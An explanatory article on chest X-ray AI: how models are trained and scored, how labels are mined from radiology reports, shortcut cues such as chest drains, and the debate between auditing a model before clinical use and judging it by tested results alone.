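# Chest X-ray AI and the case for inspecting models before clinical use

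## How chest X-ray models are trained, scored and used

Chest X-ray AI is software that takes a chest radiograph and returns a number for each abnormality on a fixed list, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Radiologists call these abnormalities findings. Research picked up after 2017, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released more than 100,000 labeled films from its archives, and several of the resulting models have matched radiologists on a test set. Such a model can still fail in a hospital, for instance because its output depends on an image feature unrelated to disease. People who work on these models disagree about what should happen before anyone uses one on patients. Some want experts to examine how the model reaches its answers, some would rely only on how well it performs in tests, and some would release it earlier and monitor it.

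### What the film shows

On a chest X-ray, air looks dark because it lets the rays through, while bone and fluid look pale because they block more of them. Everything between the breastbone and the spine appears on one flat image, so the ribs and heart overlap parts of the lung. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, describe the chest X-ray as the most common medical imaging study in the world. Doctors use it to find heart and lung disease and to check that a pacemaker or breathing tube is in the right place.

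Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) note in *ChestX-ray8* that the diseased region often takes up very little of a full-size film, which measures about 3000 by 2000 pixels. The direction of the rays and the patient's position also change how the image looks. The heart looks larger when the rays enter from the front, as they do with a portable machine at the bedside, than when they enter from the back (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019, *PadChest*). A model trained on few bedside films may therefore wrongly report an enlarged heart. Fluid around the lung forms a curved upper edge in a standing patient and a diffuse haze in one lying down.

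Pneumonia is also difficult because its appearance on an X-ray is vague and overlaps with that of other conditions. Doctors diagnose it partly from symptoms, laboratory tests and physical examination. Bustos and colleagues think it may be unrealistic to expect software to match doctors on such diagnoses from the image alone.

The appeal of automation is still clear. Bustos and colleagues report that many radiologists read more than 100 X-ray studies a day, and Johnson and colleagues cite a count of 11 radiologists for Rwanda's 12 million people in 2015.

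### Labels from reports

A developer trains a classifier on many images paired with correct labels. Hospitals have hundreds of thousands of images, along with radiologists' reports describing them in ordinary prose. Paying radiologists to review the images again is expensive, so most developers write a program that turns the reports into labels.

Wang and colleagues used radiologists' reports to label 108,948 NIH chest films for eight diseases. Their program searched the reports for disease names, then applied grammatical rules to discard those the radiologist had ruled out. Without such rules, a simple pattern search of "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" can recognize that the first finding is ruled out but miss that the other two are as well.

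*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a labeller that classifies each mention of a finding as positive, negative or uncertain. One positive mention anywhere in the report's summary makes the finding positive. If there are no positive mentions, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain. A finding that the radiologist did not mention stays blank. Phrases of doubt need separate rules because "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would otherwise match the rule for "exclude" and be labelled negative.

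Developers have to choose how to treat the uncertain labels, and their choice affects the model. In the CheXpert dataset, 12.8% of studies have an uncertain label for consolidation (air spaces in the lung filled with fluid or other material), while 6.8% have a positive one. Irvin and colleagues tried several approaches, including counting uncertain labels as present, counting them as absent and leaving them out. For atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), counting them as present worked clearly better than counting them as absent. The researchers suspect that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually mean that it is there. Counting uncertain labels as present gave the worst result for consolidation, but the differences were not statistically significant.

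Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that most recent research relies on four collections labelled largely from reports: ChestX-ray14 (the enlarged version of the NIH set), CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. For PadChest, physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand, and a neural network trained on their work labelled the rest. In *VinDr-CXR*, by contrast, Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) had 17 radiologists mark the images directly. Three worked independently on each training image, and five contributed to a consensus on each test image. Labelling this way kept the dataset smaller than the other four.

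| Dataset | Origin of the films | Images | Labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | 14, mined from reports | Rafferty and Rajan |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 224,316 | 14, mined from reports | Irvin and colleagues |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 377,110 | 14, mined from reports | Johnson and colleagues |
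| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, Spain | 160,868 | 174 findings and 19 diagnoses, from reports, partly by hand | Bustos and colleagues |
| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam | 18,000 | 28, by radiologists from the images | Nguyen and colleagues |

### How good the labels are

A labelling program can misread a radiology report. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report on a patient with lymphoma and a fever. The radiologist saw nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the CheXpert labeller marked it as present. Johnson and colleagues checked the labeller against a radiologist's hand labels for 687 MIMIC-CXR reports. It recognised 71% of the reports that ruled out pneumonia, compared with 91% of those that ruled out pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall).

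Even a program that read every report correctly would miss findings that the reports leave out. A radiologist writing to a colleague omits what the colleague already knows, and the whole report may amount to "no change compared to previous". In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner checked 50 ChestX-ray14 images per label against what he could see on them. Under a deliberately lenient rule, he accepted 60% of the pneumonia labels and 70% of the enlarged heart labels. Wang and colleagues had reported 66% and 100% after testing their program against human readings of another hospital network's reports. Oakden-Rayner accepted 14% of the emphysema labels, because most of those images showed air under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema) and not the lung disease. A chest drain was in place in 80% of the positive pneumothorax cases, often with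 no other visible feature of pneumothorax, probably because treatment had already worked. One reader's opinion is a weak standard, and his figures exclude findings that the labels missed because he reviewed only images with a positive label.

Another audit, *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), found that 194 of 1,000 studies had a report labelled abnormal but no abnormality on review of the image. Large language models have not removed the problem. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), a majority of the radiologists did not fully endorse a language model's suggested labels for 619 of 1,000 images. That count includes images where they mostly agreed with the labels, so it overstates the error rate for any single label.

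A report can be correct even when it doesn't match the image, because the radiologist who wrote it usually knew some of the patient's history, which a radiologist labelling images for a study usually doesn't. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had radiologists label 650 Cambridge studies from the image alone and from the report alone. Switching between the two sets of labels changed the models' scores and ranking, and for some findings the best model under one set did poorly under the other. Researchers who publish a score should therefore state which labels they used.

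### From image to answer

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, give a typical recipe. They shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, less than 1% of the pixels in a full-size film, and fed it to a network of 121 layers. Most of these layers pass small filters over the output of earlier ones, so that later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns. The last layer multiplies the resulting values by learned weights and adds them up, which gives one raw score $s$ per finding. A sigmoid function then squeezes that score into the range between 0 and 1:

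$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −4 becomes 0.02. The function converts the score for each finding separately, so the results need not add up to 1, since a patient can have pneumonia and fluid around the lung at once.

During training, a loss function measures how far $p$ lies from the label $y$, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent:

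$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

For an image with the finding, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, batch by batch, to reduce the total loss. The formula includes nothing about lungs or disease, so any pattern of pixels that predicts the label will lower the loss, whether or not a radiologist would accept it as a sign of the finding.

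A model's output may not be a true probability, even if it looks like one. Pneumonia is rare in ChestX-ray14, so Rajpurkar and colleagues gave more weight to errors on positive cases when they trained their pneumonia model. With $P$ positive and $N$ negative images in the training set, each positive case got the weight $N/(P+N)$ and each negative case got $P/(P+N)$. Under this weighting, the odds given by the ideal output are $N/P$ times the true odds. For an image with average risk, the true odds are $P/N$, so the two ratios cancel and the ideal output is 0.5. For example, if 1% of the training images are positive, a patient with a 1% risk of pneumonia would ideally score 0.5.

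Vision-language models train on images together with text and do not need a fixed list of labels. Fytas and colleagues describe training that moves the numerical representation of each image closer to that of its own report and further from those of other reports. A user can then enter a phrase such as "persistent atelectasis" and use its similarity to the image as the score.

Someone has to choose a threshold, also known as the operating point, to turn a model's output into a yes or a no. *CheXbreak* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient for whom a model's outputs were 0.532 for an enlarged heart (threshold 0.7), 0.123 for oedema, which is fluid in the lung tissue (threshold 0.5), and 0.394 for consolidation (threshold 0.2). The model therefore correctly reported consolidation as present and an enlarged heart as absent, although the output for the enlarged heart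 was higher. It missed the patient's oedema.

### What the scores measure

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. To judge how far to trust a flag, a doctor needs a third figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that have the finding. It depends heavily on how common the finding is.

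Take 1,000 X-rays, 20 of them with pneumothorax, and a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%.

| | Pneumothorax (20) | No pneumothorax (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 |
| Cleared | 2 | 882 |

The model flags 116 films, 18 of them correctly, so its positive predictive value is about 16%. Suppose instead that 190 of the 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax. The same sensitivity and specificity then give 171 true alarms and 81 false ones, and the positive predictive value rises to 68%. Prevalence varies this widely in real datasets. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) assembled 12 datasets, in which pneumothorax appears in under 1% of the PadChest films and 19% of those from a hospital in Nagoya, Japan. If developers enrich a test set with diseased cases, a model's flags will look more trustworthy than they would be on an ordinary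 list of patients.

Most papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case higher than a random disease-free one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Fytas and colleagues chose it to compare two sets of labels because it does not depend on a threshold and does not fall just because a disease is rare.

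A hospital has to choose a threshold score above which the model flags an X-ray. Xu and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it caught 95% of the cases with a given finding. At those thresholds, the two best models correctly cleared an average of 37% of the cases without the finding, and fewer than one in five of their flags were correct. External validation is needed to determine how far such figures apply to a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

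A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 should have the finding. AUROC does not measure this because it depends only on how the model ranks cases. Halving every output of a well-calibrated model would make its probabilities far too low without changing its AUROC. Developers can repair calibration after training, as Irvin and colleagues tried to do, by fitting a curve that maps the model's outputs to the frequencies seen in labelled cases. A curve fitted to one population may not suit another where the disease is rarer.

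### The CheXNet claim

In 2017 Rajpurkar and colleagues reported that CheXNet could detect pneumonia better than practising radiologists. Four Stanford radiologists had labelled 420 images from ChestX-ray14. The team had no independent standard for the correct labels, so it scored each of the five readers (the four radiologists and CheXNet) against each of the other four, using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.005 to 0.084.

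One of the four radiologists scored 0.442, higher than the model. All the scores are low, probably because the readers agreed so little on what counts as pneumonia, and the scoring also penalized radiologists for disagreeing with CheXNet. The radiologists and the model worked from a single frontal view without the patient's history, which is not how radiologists normally work. The result was real for its time, but the test measured agreement with other readers under restricted conditions.

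Two years later, Irvin and colleagues ran a more rigorous test on 500 studies, using the majority vote of five radiologists as the standard. Their model did better than each of three other radiologists on enlarged heart, oedema and fluid around the lung, but not better than the majority vote of those three. All three radiologists did better than the model on atelectasis. The team did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

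### What hospitals can use them for

The software has the least influence when it only marks suspected findings on the film and a radiologist reads the whole film anyway. It has more when it sorts the worklist, moving films with a suspected emergency to the top of the queue. Both Irvin and colleagues and Bustos and colleagues had this use in mind for their datasets, and US regulators place it in a different device category from marking. The radiologist still reads every film, but a case the model misses waits longer. With the model in the example above, two patients with a missed pneumothorax would wait behind 116 flagged films, 98 of them false alarms.

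In report drafting, a vision-language model writes the text, and a radiologist corrects and signs it. The radiologist starts from the draft and must notice, without help, anything the draft leaves out.

In the most autonomous use, the software reports normal films by itself, and no radiologist reads the films it clears. A film is normal only if every finding is absent, so a false alarm on any one finding stops the software from clearing a normal film. A model that checks for 14 findings with 90% specificity on each would clear only 23% of normal films if its false alarms were independent of one another. In practice, the same difficult films probably set off several false alarms at once, so the share would be higher. The maker can also raise the thresholds to clear more normal films, but the software would then miss more disease, with no radiologist to catch it. Xu and colleagues warn that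 their finding-by-finding results do not establish that any model can report whole examinations on its own.

### Three meanings of introspection

Proposals to look inside these models often use the word introspection, and it covers three different activities.

Inspecting a model before its release means examining what it relies on and how confident its predictions are, as well as how often it is right. Oakden-Rayner inspected the ChestX-ray14 training data and found many chest drains, so an inspector would want to know whether a pneumothorax model responds to the drain. Chen and colleagues inspected models, testing which patient characteristics were associated with errors in ten leading entries to the CheXpert competition. Age significantly predicted errors on enlarged heart in seven of the ten, but the average effect across models was too imprecise to support a general rule.

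In failure detection, a model or a second program attached to it estimates how reliable each output is while the model is in use. The simplest version treats an output close to the threshold as doubtful. Chen and colleagues instead trained a second classifier on the model's output and clinical data such as age and sex. It distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.88. When the estimated reliability is low, the software can abstain, which means it gives no answer and passes the case to a person.

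The word can also mean an explanation shown to the reader, most often a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the film. CheXNet came with one. Its last filtering layer produces a set of coarse grids $f_k$, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. The map for a finding $c$ adds up these grids, using the weights $w_{c,k}$ that the network applies when it scores that finding:

$$M_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, f_k$$

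When enlarged to the size of the X-ray, the map shows which regions raised the model's score, but not what in those regions raised it. A bright patch over the upper chest is equally consistent with a collapsed lung and with the drain beside it. An inspector can look for a pattern across hundreds of these maps before the model is released, whereas a radiologist has to interpret a single map while a patient waits.

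## The case for inspecting a model before it is used on patients

People who want models inspected before release accept that test scores matter, but think a hospital needs to know more than a score can show. Liu, a clinician at the University of Birmingham, and her co-authors describe a recent change of emphasis, from measuring the best performance a system can achieve to looking for the worst mistake it could make (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022, *The medical algorithmic audit*). The argument for inspection has five steps:

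1. A test score shows how often a model was right on the test cases, but not why.
2. A model that is right for the wrong reason will fail when that reason is absent.
3. A test at another hospital can share the flaw and so miss it.
4. No test set contains every abnormality that a hospital will meet.
5. Someone must therefore examine what the model relies on, and how it behaves on unfamiliar images, before patients depend on it.

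### How well each step holds up

The first step is true by definition, because sensitivity, specificity and AUROC only compare outputs with labels. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a pneumothorax detector that had an AUROC of 0.87. Among patients with a chest drain, the tube that lets the trapped air out, the figure was 0.94. Among patients without one it was 0.77. If all three figures use the same disease-free films, the overall AUROC is an average of the other two, weighted by the share $w$ of pneumothorax cases with a drain:

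$$0.87 = 0.94\,w + 0.77\,(1-w)$$

This gives a $w$ of about 0.59. The same model would have scored 0.92 on a test set with drains in 90% of the pneumothorax cases, and 0.77 on one with no drains.

One objection is that a model's reasons don't matter if it is right often enough, since doctors also prescribe drugs without fully knowing how they work. Liu and colleagues point out that every patient who takes a drug gets the same molecule, whereas an AI system's output depends on small variations in each image. The system has no clinical knowledge to tell which variations are due to disease, so the researchers want to know how it performs across the relevant features as well as on average.

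A pneumothorax detector that responded only to chest drains would be useless on X-rays without them. Real models probably mix cues, and this one must have picked up something besides the drain, because its score of 0.77 on X-rays without drains is well above chance. How much a given model depends on a shortcut has to be measured. The gap between 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without may overstate this model's dependence, because a pneumothorax without a drain is often smaller and harder for anyone to see.

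Patients whom nobody has treated yet have no drain, so a critic could not easily defend the drain detector by saying that a shortcut does no harm in a hospital where the cue is always present. Liu and colleagues would count even a correct answer as an error if it clearly came from a flawed process, because such an answer signals a high risk of later errors.

The third step is also empirical. If a second hospital also had drains in 59% of its pneumothorax cases, the detector could score 0.87 there too, and the external validation would look like a success. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) warn of this problem in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, after finding that one of their models' shortcuts, the patient's position, carried over to outside data. Developers could run better external tests by choosing some hospitals where the cue is common and others where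 it is rare, but only if they already suspect the cue. Inspection is one way to identify such cues.

Hardly anyone would dispute the fourth step, since even PadChest's long list of findings is incomplete. People disagree about how much this matters. Liu and colleagues expect a model to become less predictable as images move further from its training data, and add that it can be hard to tell which medical images are far from it. A sceptic could reply that abnormalities missing from a large test set must be rare, and that a radiologist will usually notice them. Both are empirical claims, and the second does not apply if the software clears films by itself.

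Besides the first four steps, the conclusion depends on the assumptions that inspection finds faults reliably enough to be worth doing and that patients gain more from it than they lose by waiting for the software. Critics can attack the first assumption by showing that tools such as saliency maps miss faults, and the second by arguing for earlier release with monitoring. DeGrave and colleagues nevertheless call explainable AI a prerequisite to clinical deployment. Liu and colleagues have less confidence in the tools. They consider the results weak evidence of risk on their own and use them to decide where to look.

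### Auditing a pneumothorax detector

"The medical algorithmic audit" gives the most detailed account of what such an inspection would involve. Liu and colleagues adapted their audit from a general framework for auditing AI by Raji and colleagues. Both versions include an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team lists in advance the ways a process could go wrong. Liu and colleagues' main example is a hip fracture detector, but the steps also apply to chest X-rays. Suppose a hospital is considering software that moves films with a suspected pneumothorax to the top of the radiologists' worklist.

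The auditors begin with scoping, where they write down what the software is for and what good it should do. Here it is meant to speed up treatment by sorting the worklist for adult patients, with a radiologist still reading every film. The auditors also name any outcome too serious to accept, such as a large untreated pneumothorax left at the bottom of the list. Scoping already points to a problem with the overall AUROC, which combines patients with and without drains. Doctors usually know about a pneumothorax they have drained, so most of the benefit must come from patients without drains.

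The next stage is mapping. The auditors trace each film from the X-ray machine to the software and on to the radiologist, look up known faults of similar systems, and list what could fail. They then rank the failures by severity, by how often they are likely to occur, and by how easily staff would notice them in time. In the hip fracture audit, severity and occurrence each ran from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and an occurrence of 4 meant several times a day. The auditors left out the third element because staff could not easily detect most of the failures. A ranking for the pneumothorax detector might look like this, with invented scores:

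| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a pneumothorax in a patient without a drain | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Mistakes a skin fold on a bedside film for the edge of the lung | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Flags a drain although the lung has already re-expanded | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Receives a child's film, which the maker excluded | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the product as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for it. It only helps the auditors decide what to test first.

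The auditors then collect the intended-use statement, earlier test results, a summary of the model, and a datasheet describing how the developer gathered and labelled the training films. The films themselves are less useful than the datasheet, because a deep learning model can make almost no errors on its training data and still do badly on other data. If the datasheet shows that the pneumothorax labels came from reports and that nobody recorded drains, the auditors have a reason to check for drains.

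Makers rarely share a model's code and weights, for commercial reasons. Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit without them, by submitting new films and recording the outputs. Much of what they call an audit therefore doesn't require looking inside the network. It is closer to testing than to inspection, though auditors choose the tests to find out why the model fails.

Auditors start testing by going through the missed cases and false alarms, looking for features the films share and for surprising mistakes. In the hip fracture audit, abnormal bones and joints appeared repeatedly among the errors, so the auditors labelled every such hip in the dataset and found an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) reports that the audit also found a drop in sensitivity at the preset threshold,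 a problem that a good AUROC can hide. With the pneumothorax detector, auditors might notice that few of the missed cases have a drain, while many of the false alarms do.

Auditors would then test the model on subgroups of patients. Some characteristics, such as age and sex, are usually on record. Others, such as whether a patient has a chest drain, depend on the task, and someone has to label them by hand. Liu and colleagues treat the results as findings to confirm in a larger sample, because small groups give imprecise figures and making many comparisons produces false positives. If auditors made 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level on a model with no real weakness, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent weakness.

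A subgroup gap also can't prove that the drain itself causes the higher scores, but adversarial testing, in which auditors alter the input and watch the output, gives stronger evidence. They could digitally add a drain to films of healthy lungs and erase it from films with a pneumothorax. If the scores rise and fall with the drain, while similar edits elsewhere on the film have little effect, the model is responding to the drain. The edits have to look realistic, or the model may respond to the editing instead.

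Finally, the auditors compare their findings with the intended use and write a report that includes the test results, the remaining risks and the decisions taken. The developer might retrain the detector with more untreated cases, or lower its threshold and accept more false alarms. The hospital can't change the model, but it can add human checks, restrict the software to certain patients or refuse to use it. Restricting the software isn't always possible, because staff may be unable to recognise the affected patients beforehand, and doing so may leave some groups with worse care. Liu and colleagues also want repeat audits after release and minimum performance levels agreed in advance. If performance fell below those levels, the hospital would stop using the software immediately.

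The proposal leaves open who should carry out the audit, which needs both clinical and computing skills that few people combine. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that imaging departments appoint a suitably trained radiologist to audit their AI systems regularly. The evidence for the proposal consists of examples. The hip fracture case shows that an audit can uncover a weakness hidden by the overall error rate, but it does not show that hospitals using audits harm fewer patients.

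### What guidelines ask for

FUTURE-AI, a guideline for AI in healthcare, is the broadest statement of good practice. Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025) published it in the *BMJ* on behalf of 117 experts from 50 countries, who agreed on its 30 recommendations over two years of surveys, comments and meetings. Two of the recommendations deal with explainability. In the preprint, Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023) first ask developers to decide with users, at the design stage, whether explanations are needed. They consider explanations critical for diagnosis, for example, but unnecessary for outlining structures on an image. If explanations are needed, developers should decide whether to explain the model's general behaviour or each individual answer.

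The other recommendation is that developers evaluate the explanations, first measuring whether they are correct and then studying how they affect users' confidence and clinical performance. Suggested checks include whether the explanations point to shortcuts, stay stable when the input changes slightly, or make clinicians rely too heavily on the software.

FUTURE-AI grades each of its 30 recommendations as "recommended" or "highly recommended". For software intended for clinical use, 26 received the higher grade, including testing on outside data and checking performance at the local hospital. Evaluating explanations was one of the four that received the lower grade. FUTURE-AI therefore supports inspection but puts more weight on external and local testing. Its experts decided against requiring third parties to carry out clinical evaluations, which they considered impractical on a large scale,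 especially where resources are limited. The recommendations rest on expert agreement, which is weaker evidence than a trial of them would be.

In its *ESR Essentials* practice recommendations, the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics calls FUTURE-AI an excellent source for extending the standard method of assessing health technologies to radiology AI.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also discussed this question at a workshop in March 2025 with people from industry, the health service and universities. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not formal policy, records the view that regulators who can't see how an algorithm works are less able to predict its failures. It also reports that some users would adopt a system on performance alone, while others want to know why it gave an answer. The workshop's main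 example was a tool for planning cancer treatment, so it offers little direct guidance on X-rays.

### Models that people can follow from the start

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build interpretable models for such decisions instead of building opaque ones and then trying to explain them. An interpretable model is restricted in form so that people can follow its calculation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) allows an exception only where a black box is "absolutely necessary", and expresses doubt that one ever is.

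For pneumothorax, one could imagine software that first rates three visible features from 0 to 1: a line at the edge of the lung ($e$), missing lung markings beyond that line ($m$) and a drain ($d$). It would then add them up with weights that anyone can read:

$$s = w_1 e + w_2 m + w_3 d$$

An inspector who saw a large $w_3$ would know that the drain was raising the score, and the developer could set that weight to zero. A shortcut could still remain, because a neural network would probably have to rate the features, and its rating for the lung edge might respond to the drain.

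Rudin gives several arguments against explaining a black box afterwards. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. One that matches 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which. An explanation can also predict the model's outputs well while using different information. For example, drains and pneumothorax often occur together, so the rule "flagged because of the drain" might fit a detector's outputs closely even if the detector ignored drains. Rudin also criticizes saliency maps, with an example in which the map of the evidence that a photograph shows a husky looks almost the same as the map of the evidence that it shows a flute.

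She also points out that people who use a model often have information that the model lacks. A doctor may know, for example, that a colleague inserted a drain an hour ago. A doctor who can't tell whether the score already reflects the drain has no good way to combine the two pieces of information.

Rudin calls it a myth that models must lose accuracy to be interpretable. The usual objection to interpretable models is that such a loss would harm patients. If 20 of 1,000 films show a pneumothorax, for example, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% means one more missed case. But when Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped her team correct the data and improve its predictions by more than that.

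But that example, like much of her case, concerns data with meaningful features, such as the age of a cable or a person's number of past crimes, rather than the raw pixels of an X-ray. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, though she believes developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. We can't tell from her results in other fields how much accuracy a chest X-ray model would lose if it were made interpretable.

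The comparison also depends on the test set. If many of the X-rays show chest drains, an opaque detector might beat an interpretable one because it has learned to recognise the drains. To find out how much interpretability reduces accuracy, researchers would have to compare the two on X-rays of patients who haven't yet been treated.

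## The case for judging a model by tested results alone

Other researchers think a hospital needs to know how well a model performs, on which patients and under what conditions, but not how it reaches its answers. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position reliabilism and credits the philosopher Alex John London with first setting it out, in 2019. London would let doctors use a model that nobody understands, but only for the specific task on which it has passed its tests, and he wants those tests to include trials on patients.

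### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London begins with how little medicine knows about causes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, but its mechanism is still uncertain.

Doctors have sometimes harmed patients by relying on convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than a plausible theory of why something should work when knowledge of causes is incomplete. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless its supporters can show a benefit that makes up for the disease a less accurate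 model would miss.

The rules of evidence-based medicine, the leading school of thought on how doctors should weigh evidence, reflect a similar preference. As Grote describes them, randomised trials rank highest and expert opinion lowest, while laboratory findings about mechanisms mainly help researchers interpret clinical results. In 2022, McCoy and colleagues argued that explaining an AI model is like reasoning about a drug's mechanism, because it has value only if it leads to something else, such as better performance or trust. They added that doctors' judgement can be just as hard to explain.

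London also has an answer to the problem of shortcuts. He discusses a neural network that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia and rated those with asthma as lower risk than average. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The researchers who reported the case took it as a reason to prefer models that people can read and correct. London thinks the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, which was the question its data could answer. It would mislead only someone who wanted to know who would die without that care.

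The same reasoning applies to a pneumothorax detector that does better on films with chest drains, which are used to treat the condition. If a hospital wants to find untreated cases, it should test the detector on untreated cases. But the hospital would still need a reason to suspect that drains affect the results, and inspecting the model could provide one.

### Why an explanation can mislead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticized the explanations themselves in a 2021 article, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. Holm (2023) sets out their reasoning in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. A heatmap doesn't show what the model responded to in the highlighted region, so the doctor has to guess, and people tend to assume that the model noticed whatever they would have noticed. The doctor may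 then become more confident without learning anything about whether the output is correct.

In the earlier example, 18 of 116 flagged films show a pneumothorax. Suppose the heatmap highlights the edge of the lung in 80% of the correct flags and 80% of the false alarms. A doctor who sees this pattern should still put the chance of pneumothorax at 16%, because the pattern is equally common in both groups. If the heatmap highlighted the lung edge in only 40% of the false alarms, the chance would rise to 27%. A heatmap is therefore useful only to the extent that it looks different when the model is wrong, and researchers have to measure whether it does.

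HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Babic and colleagues, who say explainable AI produces "ersatz understanding". *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* also warns that a doctor may reject a sound model because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that many researchers misuse p-values, yet nobody thinks this justifies abandoning significance tests. They would train users instead. But they concede that the criticism is more serious for images than for medical records. A doctor who learns that a patient's glucose level drove a prediction can judge whether that makes sense, whereas a highlighted patch of pixels has no such clear meaning. Holm suggests that a written caption could narrow the gap, but the caption would also have to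 describe correctly what the model did.

The criticism targets explanations of single outputs. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that the same methods can be useful across many cases, which is how an inspector would use them. The two camps also share members. A year after the article on false hope, Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner co-wrote the medical algorithmic audit with Liu and colleagues, who cite the shortage of reliable explanation methods as one reason hospitals need audits. According to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), the team wants developers and users to share responsibility for audits.

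A person can distrust heatmaps and still want an auditor to check whether a detector depends on chest drains. The two sides disagree about a model that passes its tests even though an audit shows it relies on the wrong cue. Liu and colleagues would count some of its correct answers as errors. Someone who judged by results alone would use the model, provided the tests included enough patients without the cue.

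### The comparison with drugs

Much of the case for relying on results depends on a comparison between models and drugs, which has the following steps:

1. Doctors are right to prescribe some drugs although nobody knows how they work.
2. They are right because trials have shown that these drugs do more good than harm.
3. Trials can provide equally good evidence about a chest X-ray model.
4. Doctors would therefore be right to use a model that has passed such trials, even if nobody knows how it works.

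The use of aspirin and lithium makes it hard to deny that doctors may use unexplained treatments. Cinà and colleagues call the comparison between such treatments and AI misguided, and argue that medicine may need to fix its tolerance of unexplained treatments rather than extend it. They also point out that only specialists may operate X-ray machines, so medicine demands some understanding of its more complex tools. Both points are fair, but neither shows that a doctor should withhold something that works.

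Trials may not provide all the justification, since someone must first decide what is worth testing. London notes that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and he takes this as a sign that theories about mechanisms are unreliable. Cinà and colleagues draw a different lesson from the low success rate of drug trials. Because trials are slow and expensive, they want developers to use explanation methods to discard implausible models beforehand. They propose this as a complement to trials, and they think developers need not choose between testing and explaining.

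The comparison is weakest where it assumes that evidence about a model stays valid for as long, and applies as widely, as evidence about a drug. The drug is the same for every patient, as Liu and colleagues noted, whereas the films a model receives vary with the X-ray machine, the patients and the way doctors treat them. Grote observes that researchers often expect a drug to work in ordinary practice as it did in a trial, if the trial included the relevant groups of patients. A model that did well in a trial may do badly at another hospital in the same city. The difference is one of degree, because philosophers also dispute how widely the results of drug trials apply.

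Performance can even change within one hospital while the software stays the same. For example, a detector might catch 95% of pneumothoraces in patients with a drain and 70% in patients without one. If 60% of the cases have drains, its overall sensitivity is 85%. If doctors then stop draining small pneumothoraces and the share with drains falls to 20%, sensitivity drops to 75%.

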